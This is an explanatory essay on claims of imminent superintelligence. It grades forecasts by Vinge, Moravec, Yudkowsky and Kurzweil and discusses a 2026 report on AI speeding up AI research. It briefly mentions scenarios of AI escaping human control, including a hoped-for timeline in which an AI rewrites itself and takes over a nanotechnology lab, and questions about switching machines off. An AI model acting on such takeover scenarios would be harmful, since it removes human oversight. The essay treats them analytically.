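# Claims of imminent superintelligence and how they have compared with the evidence, from the 1990s to 2026

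## What does "the singularity" mean, and what would show that it had arrived?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point where a quantity becomes infinite, such as the density of matter at the centre of a black hole. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied it to technology in the 1950s, but its present use goes back to *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA symposium. Since then, writers, AI researchers and heads of companies have announced many times that the singularity is near, and recently some have said that it has arrived.

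Whether they are right depends a good deal on which singularity they mean. The term refers to at least three ideas, and the same news can be strong evidence for one and no evidence for another.

### Three ideas that share a name

The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under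 control.

The argument plausibly shows that a machine could build a better one, but not how large each later improvement would be or how much effort it would take. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction (Yudkowsky, 2007). For it to keep growing, each improvement must trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average, k, is 0.8, one improvement leads to 0.8 more, then 0.64, and the whole chain adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 improvements before it dies out. If k is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements. A machine cleverer than any engineer could have a k above or below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states a similar condition for AI research, that a gain in research ability must raise productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty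 of the next gain. Under that condition, reaching a particular level of intelligence does not determine whether the process takes off.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops by what AI must improve. The first type requires only better software, the second also requires better chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, requires improvements in chip production as well. The full-stack version has the longest delays because building new factories takes far longer than training new models.

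Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway and concluded that we cannot predict what would follow it. He allowed several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever comes first, he thought, our old models of the world will fail at that point. He said science-fiction writers had already met this problem, because their most careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". Good had made a similar admission in passing when he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

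To illustrate Vinge's point, Yudkowsky says you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. The example is weaker than it looks, because you can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the details. A spectator who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict, with some confidence, that it would beat him.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as the steep part of a curve of technological progress that began long before computers. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress grows exponentially because each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and that the rate of growth also increases because success attracts more resources. He also argued that when one method reaches its limits, as he expected the shrinking of transistors to do, another takes over. He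 estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, which would fit a century of progress at the 2001 rate into 25 years, and about 20,000 years of it into the twenty-first century.

Those figures result from counting every decade at the speed reached by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40, for a total of 100 in 25 years. Ten full decades contribute 20,460. If the rate instead doubles smoothly over each decade, the century's total is about 14,800 years, and the first hundred take 30 years. Kurzweil also held that the acceleration was itself speeding up, which might account for the difference. The total is very sensitive to how the acceleration is modeled, and nobody has a unit for "a year of progress" that would let an outsider check it.

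In Kurzweil's account, growth stays finite at the singularity, with no mathematical break, and only looks like a rupture to people with brains like ours. He therefore thought, unlike Vinge, that we can say meaningful things about life afterwards.

Yudkowsky's essay sorted these ideas into three schools, which he called Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good and himself), and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are that technological progress speeds up further progress, that minds better than ours would make the future very strange, and that such minds could improve minds further. These are compatible, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what the world will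 be like in 2099. Strict followers of Vinge would have to object that nobody can know this, and strict followers of Good that progress will by then be far ahead of the curve.

### One finding, several verdicts

A November 2026 report shows how much depends on the definition chosen. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal index of model ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control.

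The finding supports Kurzweil's core claim, because a technology is helping to make its own next version. It fits his smooth curve less well, because the rate nearly doubled within a year rather than over a decade, though one company's test scores are narrow evidence against a law about all technology. For Good's argument, the finding is only suggestive. Part of the loop is in place, with people inside it, but a one-off boost from better tools would at first look the same as the start of a chain reaction. The finding does not support Vinge's idea of a limit to prediction, because METR could still measure the pace, put an interval around it and look ahead. METR thinks, as an Anthropic co-founder relates in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the pace could by default accelerate further.

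Two writers published essays on the same day that interpreted the report differently. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, concluded that a crude form of recursive improvement is already happening. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, was sceptical and asked what the "self" in the phrase refers to. Both pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and that it had withheld evidence. The withheld evidence is a serious caveat. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. But both writers knew of the same caveats, so they must disagree partly about what counts as self-improvement.

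In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (July 2026), Gary Marcus, a critic of AI claims, tested the definitions one at a time. He was responding to talk of the singularity from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, and complained that neither had defined it. He found that people could still switch the machines off, that people had not merged with machines through brain implants (a definition he took from an interview with Kurzweil), that the future had not become harder to foresee, and that no system came near Good's ultraintelligent machine. His case is strongest on Good's machine, because Good said what it would have to do. His claim that people can still switch the machines off is harder to assess, because nobody has tried it on the scale that would matter. All of these tests show only whether the singularity has arrived, so a world one year away from an intelligence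 explosion might well fail every one.

### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, a news report of November 2026, defines it as matching or exceeding human performance on most cognitive tasks, and The Indian Express as outperforming people on most tasks. Marcus's standard is a system as good as the best human. A machine may equal an ordinary office worker years before it equals the best specialist in every field, so two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may differ only in their definitions.

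Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has used a stricter wording, "in every way", which would not be met while humans kept even one advantage. Outlook India notes that there is no agreed technical threshold. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog that thought for a thousand years might still have no human insight.

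Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Two papers from 2026 warn against picturing this as a program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* uses "self" only to describe the structure of the process, in which AI helps AI research and the research yields AI that helps more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows the loop to include people, automated tests and data centres as well as AI agents, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It adds that AI doing a larger share of the work does not by itself demonstrate such a process. The Indian Express reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. Anthropic may already have begun recursive self-improvement by the papers' broad definition, but it has not by the newspaper's narrower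 one.

### Four meanings of "self-improving"

The systems that headlines call "self-improving" have little in common. Two questions help to tell them apart: what does the system improve, and who checks that the change is an improvement? *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) used these questions to sort 1,250 research papers.

A program that learns from its own play is at the modest end of self-improvement. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, with the rules of chess determining who won, and finish far stronger than it started. But it still uses the learning method its programmers wrote, and it has not become better at designing chess programs. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement". It tends to level off once there is nothing more to learn from the standard.

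Some AI systems improve one part of AI development while people direct the work. Examples include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better algorithms, and models that write much of a company's code for engineers to approve. The word "recursive" is partly justified because the output feeds back into AI, but a faster piece of code makes the next piece easier to find only up to a point. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who calls improvement within a fixed framework "weak" and expects diminishing returns from it. He reserves "strong" for systems that improve their own ability to improve. The paper adds that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

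A third and more ambitious thing is AI that leads research while people set the goals. Such a system would propose the experiments, run them and decide what to try next, and its human managers would say which problems matter. The evidence from Anthropic lies somewhere short of this. METR found that much of the acceleration came from researchers who used the models as assistants, with "some signs" of a larger autonomous role soon, and in the co-founder's summary its view is that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Chen and colleagues locate the obstacle in judgment. Self-training works where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, and goes wrong where it cannot, and choosing which questions deserve an answer is harder still to automate. Nearly all the papers in their collection kept a person somewhere in a position to audit the result.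 (What companies do and don't publish is missing from any such count, and the companies are where the most advanced work happens.)

The final case is AI that builds its successor alone, with each generation taking less time than the one before. Readers of Good have this in mind. It combines two claims, that AI can build its successor without help and that progress accelerates, and either could be true without the other. An AI might build its successor unaided while each generation took longer and cost more than the last, which would fit The Indian Express's use of "recursive self-improvement" but would not be Good's explosion. Progress might also accelerate sharply with people still involved. To establish both claims, we would want several generations in a row, a record of what people contributed to each, and a measure of progress that separates better research from bigger computers. As of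 November 2026, no company has shown an AI that develops its successor unaided.

### How to score a claim

A forecast needs a date, a probability and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that let someone other than the forecaster judge whether it was right or wrong. Good came close to meeting this standard. He had defined an ultraintelligent machine, and in a passage that Vinge quotes, he called it "more probable than not" that one would exist within the twentieth century. The forecast failed because the century ended without one.

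Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probability, and his criteria are loose. He wrote in the same paper that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If a person plus a computer can count as a superhuman intelligence, as one of his four routes allows, a generous judge could have said in 1993 that the singularity had arrived. Marcus set clearer criteria in a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which uses a list of ten tasks. By Marcus's count, AI could do no more than two of them in July 2026. He has a stake in the result, but anyone with the list can redo the count.

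The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual way to grade probability forecasts. It equals (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, from 0 to 1, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.49, so the more cautious forecaster scores worse. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, which makes 0.25 a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Good's "more probable than not" means a probability above 50%, so his score is worse than 0.25, but it can't be calculated exactly because he never gave a number.

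Unlikely things do happen, so an average over many forecasts is more informative than a single score. If three out of ten predicted breakthroughs arrive on time, a forecaster who gave each of them 90% averages 0.57 and one who gave each 30% averages 0.21. Squaring the gap also rewards honesty. If you believe the chance is q and announce p, you should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q. A sceptic who exaggerates by saying "never" should expect the same penalty as an enthusiast who exaggerates by the same amount.

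No one can prove a forecast of "soon" wrong, because it sets no deadline. In November 2026, Outlook India reported that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, had written, "Superintelligence is arriving". He would be right if it appeared next spring, but if it had not appeared by 2040, he could still say it was arriving. "Within thirty years" has the same problem when the speaker renews it every year. Vinge named specific years to avoid what he called "relative-time ambiguity", after the writer Charles Platt pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

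## What did the singularity predictions of the 1990s say, and what became of them?

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) contains two predictions of when the singularity would happen, and people often treat them as one. In the abstract of the original version, he wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and added that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He presented the paper at the end of March 1993, so the thirty years ran out in March 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, a range with four years left as of November 2026.

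The thirty-year deadline is a little hard to judge because of the phrase "technological means". Someone could argue that the chips and methods of 2023 were already sufficient, but that nobody had yet put them together properly. In the body of the paper, however, Vinge dropped the qualification and wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. That prediction failed, unless a person using a good workstation counts as greater-than-human intelligence.

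Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 has done better so far, because nothing superhuman appeared before 2005. Some of his admirers wanted a more precise date. *The Spike*, by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, describes a talk in which Vinge said that fans had formed a "2014 Club" and then, with a smile, gave the day as May 13 (*Excerpts from The Spike*). In notes that he added to his paper in 2003, Vinge still called the range reasonable. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he considered a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting years, whose exact beginning and end might be "a matter of debate". In that case, people may still disagree in 2031 about whether he was right.

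### The signs Vinge told readers to watch for

Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, until only a small elite did productive work and "true technological unemployment" arrived. He also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to catch on. By 1993 he thought the delay was more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He thought the event itself would probably surprise even the researchers who set it off, who would protest that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

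Some of the predicted signs have appeared. AI does part of the work of programmers and illustrators, and talk of the singularity has moved from science fiction into statements by company heads. Ideas also spread faster, but the internet would have caused that whether or not superhuman machines were on the way, so it is weak evidence. Unemployment is a better test, and mass technological unemployment has not occurred.

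Vinge also described what we should see if the singularity was not coming. Hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate enough of the design work to keep it rising. We would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". The speed of a single processor did almost stop rising from about 2005, but chipmakers put many processors side by side and total computing power kept growing.

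By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the best argument against his prediction, which was that even with enough computing power, we might not be able to write software that organises the parts into something superhuman. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each doubling of computing power would add the same amount of improvement, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in software. This alone would not rule out superhuman software, because a logarithm has no upper limit.

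He named two trends to watch: progress in large software projects and in applying ideas from biology to massively parallel systems. Most of the change came from the second. Today's language models are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by brain cells. Engineers train them on thousands of chips at once instead of writing the rules by hand.

### Moravec's arithmetic, from the retina to the brain

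Vinge's confidence rested largely on hardware, and for hardware he relied on Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina reports about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each of these detections, so matching the retina takes

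1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 trillion instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the weak one because it assumes that every cubic centimetre of brain does as much useful computing as the same volume of retina. Moravec's paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by those numbers would give only 1 trillion instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he explained that he had scaled by neuron count in his book *Mind Children* (1988) but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. Instructions per second may also be the wrong unit. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*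 points out that much of the work in large computers is moving information around, and that the same seems to be true of the brain, so a count of operations may miss much of what matters.

Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. Matching Deep Blue would therefore take about 3 trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion Deep Blue beat in 1997, could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check adds very little support for his estimate.

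Errors of this size matter less than one might expect. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold mistake about the brain moves the date by only five years, and a hundredfold mistake by ten. Moravec's own estimates changed by that much:

| When he made the estimate | Brain, in operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
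| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The date slipped by more than forty years, but the early predictions depended on huge projects that nobody funded, so they aren't simply failed forecasts. Accounts also differ on what *Mind Children* predicted. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue, has Moravec projecting "strong AI" for about 2010. The two accounts are compatible if 2010 was the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, though such a machine is not the same as strong AI.

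### What the hardware has delivered

Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. AI programs at the time typically had about 500 MIPS to work with, so his prediction required a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If computing power kept doubling every 12 months, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. Doubling every 18 months would take until 2024, and doubling every 24 months until 2033.

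The middle figure was about right. In January 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at a list price of $1,999, which is about $1,000 in 1998 money. Nvidia rates it at roughly 105 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second. Supercomputers reached these speeds much earlier. By 2004, as Moravec reported, Virginia Tech had spent about $6 million linking 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded the 10 trillion figure in *Mind Children*. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion in 2005, well within the decade he had allowed.

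The RTX 5090, however, reaches its rated speed only on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces, such as graphics and neural networks, whereas Moravec was counting general-purpose instructions. He also allowed 100 terabytes of memory, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and expected memory to keep growing in step with speed. The card has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times too little.

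Moravec also answered engineers who said that growth in computing power was about to end. They had said so in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, and again in 1996 at around 0.1 micrometres. He was right that growth would continue, but partly wrong about how. He expected chips to adopt quantum-interference components within about a decade, but the industry instead kept shrinking more conventional transistors.

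### What did not follow from the hardware

Writers at the time knew that a computer as powerful as a brain would not necessarily be a mind. *Brain limits*, which estimates the brain's power by other methods, says that the hardware will soon be sufficient but that "the software remains a major challenge". Moravec argued that software would keep up because AI had always improved as fast as researchers' machines did. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 a patch of grey, and with 100 a road. He blamed the slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on AI researchers being stuck at about 1 MIPS throughout, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

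The argument reasonably shows that weak computers had held AI back, but he also needed to show that nothing else would hold it back once computers were powerful enough. Blue Gene/L came close to testing this directly. By Moravec's measure, it matched the human brain's computing power in 2005, but nobody knew how to program it to do what a small child does.

He could answer that nobody was going to tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person when real people were so much cheaper. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He was wrong, though he had nearly identified the reason himself. He predicted that big computers "at the factory" would learn from large sets of examples, under human supervision, and that companies would then copy the results into huge numbers of cheaper machines. Companies now train AI models in much the same way.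 Because one training run can serve millions of customers, it is worth spending far more on it than the price of one person's labour, and AI companies did so.

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The water had covered arithmetic first and had reached the foothills, chess and theorem-proving. The peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which he expected to be covered within another half century, by about 2048. Computers learned to hold a conversation well before that date, but robots still do manual work badly in most homes. Faster hardware did help, as he said, but it was a poor guide to the order in which computers would gain these abilities.

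The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious version of the case in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 100,000 trillion operations a second, and expected the best computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Supercomputers met both dates. For the software, he looked mainly to neuroscience, and thought it plausible that researchers would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to imitate them within about 15 years. Researchers did not reach that understanding in time, and the neural networks that succeeded relied more on data and computing power than on detailed knowledge of the brain. Bostrom's paper sets out the case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, a deadline of 2033 that has not yet passed. He later added that, overall,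 he gave it less than a 50% chance.

### Yudkowsky's shrinking years

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996, and he revised it for several years; *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) is a late version. It begins by asking what happens to the doubling of computing speeds once computer-based AIs do the research. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted the answer. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once AIs are doing the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total is

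2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time speed has, on paper, become infinite. Putting in the computing speeds of the day and an estimate for the brain, Yudkowsky got 2021.

The year passed without any such event. The sum is correct, but it depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. Suppose each doubling takes w times as much work as the last. The AIs are twice as fast each time, so each doubling takes w/2 times as long as the one before. If w is 1.5, the series still converges, but after 8 years instead of 4. If w is 2, every doubling takes two years and progress stays exponential, as it was before. If w is above 2, each doubling takes longer than the last. In his opening argument, Yudkowsky assumes that w is 1 without giving a reason. He also assumes that chip factories speed up along with the minds that design the chips.

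It also assumes, as Moravec's argument did, that AIs of human ability will appear once computers match the brain's raw power. Yudkowsky later rejected this assumption. In 2021, the year his own calculation had pointed to, he published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which argued against predicting AI dates from estimates of the brain and called the practice "the trick that never works".

Some of Yudkowsky's other early dates were hopes rather than forecasts. *The next 100 months* (1999) gives his "hoped-for timeline", in which an AI begins rewriting itself at nine in the morning on January 8, 2008, takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory an hour later, and completes the singularity by two in the afternoon. He also made a forecast that proved wrong. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a hostile article, quotes him as saying in the early 2000s that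 his team would build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". He has since disowned nearly everything he wrote in those years.

### Salvation, doom and the "rapture of the nerds"

All these writers began with a chart of what computers cost and ended with predictions about the fate of humanity. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought it might bring immortality or human extinction, and he doubted that extinction was the worst possibility. The smooth trends in the charts made these larger predictions seem better supported than they were. Readers who had watched computers improve for decades could accept the hardware date and hardly notice that they were also accepting a claim about humanity's future.

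People noticed the resemblance to religion early. In December 1996 Yudkowsky was already defending himself in a mailing-list thread called "Singularity-worship". He had written that the "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996) he conceded that this must have sounded like pure faith, but insisted that he had reached it through a long chain of reasoning about goals. He also wrote that he could not work out the meaning of life, so he had adopted an interim one, which was to use the singularity to find it. *The Singularitarian Principles*, another of his early texts, defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about.

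The phrase "rapture of the nerds" compares belief in the singularity to the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven at the end of days. A version of it appears in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), and the science-fiction writer Charles Stross later used it in the title of a mock guidebook that dated human-level AI to just after 11:14 a.m. on Sunday, July 16, 2017. In *Thought Experiments*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow said he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. Broderick (2012), who was sympathetic, suggested that it might be "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both" (the Parousia is the second coming of Christ).

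In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the fullest comparison of the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel out of place in the world, expect a new one to replace it soon, and expect to enter it in better bodies. Moravec fits this well, because in *Mind Children* he describes a robot surgeon moving a person's mind into a machine.

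The comparison with predictions of the end of the world does not show that the forecasts were false. In 1950 a physicist who warned about the hydrogen bomb sounded much like a preacher who warned that fire from the sky would destroy whole cities, and the physicist was right. But if people would find a story attractive whether or not it was true, the number of clever people who believe it is weaker evidence for it, and we have to go back to the arguments. The comparison also suggests checking what believers do when a predicted date passes. Vinge had said in advance what failure would look like, and Moravec published the arithmetic behind each new estimate, which people who predict the end of the world seldom do.

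### How the idea reached a wider public

Until 2000 most of this argument took place among science-fiction readers, roboticists and members of a few mailing lists. In April of that year Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy accepted the forecasts of hardware growth. He expected that by 2030 people would be building machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this would be enough for what Moravec and Kurzweil had in mind. The prospect horrified him. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier weapons because they might copy themselves, and he called on scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. His essay got attention that Vinge's paper never had, because he had helped build the computer industry. Joy gave no date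 for his central fear, a disaster caused by self-copying technology, so it can't be scored as a prediction.

Three months later, in July 2000, Yudkowsky and two backers created the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He had proposed such an organisation in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), which set out the technologies and money he thought it would take to reach the singularity. The institute first aimed to build superhuman AI, which Joy wanted people to give up. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that such an AI would not be ethical by default, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to the dangers of AI and eventually to campaigning for a halt to its development.

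Joy traced his alarm to an evening in 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a conference and heard him say that technological change was about to speed up. He went home with an advance copy of part of Kurzweil's next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which listed predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099.

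## How accurate have Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions been?

Kurzweil made more gradable predictions than any other singularity forecaster. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes the computers, schools, roads and wars of 2009 item by item. After that year ended, Kurzweil rated his predictions for it 86% correct. Volunteers rated the same predictions between 30% and 42% correct, and another group rated his predictions for 2019 about 24% correct. Much of the gap comes from disagreement over what words such as "common" mean and how late a prediction can come true and still count.

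Kurzweil's best-known dates are still in the future. He expects a computer to pass for a human in conversation by 2029, which he treats as human-level AI, and he puts the singularity in 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he defined the singularity as a period of change "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* criticizes this definition as vaguer than earlier ones, and it would be hard to judge whether it had been met.

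### From the law to the list

Kurzweil derives his dates from the law of accelerating returns. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) limits the law to information technologies. Critics had asked when razors would reach eight blades, and Kurzweil replied that razors are not an information technology. He wrote that the capacity and performance per dollar of information technologies grow along smooth exponential curves, even through wars and recessions. His main example is computing since the 1890 US census, where he says this growth continued through five technologies, the latest being the integrated circuits of Moore's law.

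He also called the growth of computing "doubly exponential", which means the doubling time keeps shrinking. But the doubling time for home computers has grown longer since the late 1990s. Dan Luu, a programmer who graded several futurists, thinks Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored its causes. Chip engineers at the time already expected the period of fast growth to end.

Many of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about what people would wear, buy and do, so even a perfect law of computing power would not have made them all correct. He also predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but looked true a few months later, when a pandemic closed offices and schools. The technology had been good enough for years, but people had preferred to meet in person.

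### Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' marks

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together, these two groups made up 94% of the predictions. In his full analysis, dated October 2010, he counted 147 predictions in the same book: 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. By this count, the first two groups made up 86%.

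Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade the predictions. For his *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers graded statements from a list of 172 about 2009 as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Only one volunteer graded all 172. A second group used Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points, and graded the predictions more harshly.

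In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Thirty-four people, 24 of whom graded every statement, gave 3,078 grades. Half of the grades were a plain "false".

| Who graded | Predictions for | Number of items | Counted as right | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
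| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil's remaining grades were "partly correct", and the volunteers' were "cannot decide". If every "cannot decide" for 2009 had counted as correct, he would have scored only 54% with one group of volunteers and 43% with the other.

The graders of the 2019 list agreed with each other moderately well. Armstrong numbered the grades from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation for each statement. The average was 0.97, compared with 0 if everyone agrees, about 1.4 if the graders spread evenly over all five grades, and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged "false". Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

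These volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and many read LessWrong, an internet forum that Yudkowsky founded. They may also have been unaware of some products that existed. Nobody showed them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether their grades would rise, so we can't tell how much of the gap between their grades and his comes from what they didn't know and how much from his grading himself generously.

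It is also unclear what a good score would be. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so he has no Brier score. If we assume he was 90% sure of each one and leave out the undecided grades, the nine volunteers' marks give him about 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every time. But a detailed claim about the world ten years ahead can fail in many ways, and most such claims probably have less than a 50% chance of being right. Armstrong thought getting even 30% right was far better than chance, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

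Luu arrived at a much lower figure, 7%, by checking a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had cited as evidence for the 86%. The 86% came from a different list, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. In one of Luu's examples, from 2001, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu found that the real gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil expected the change by 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

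### What counts as "common"?

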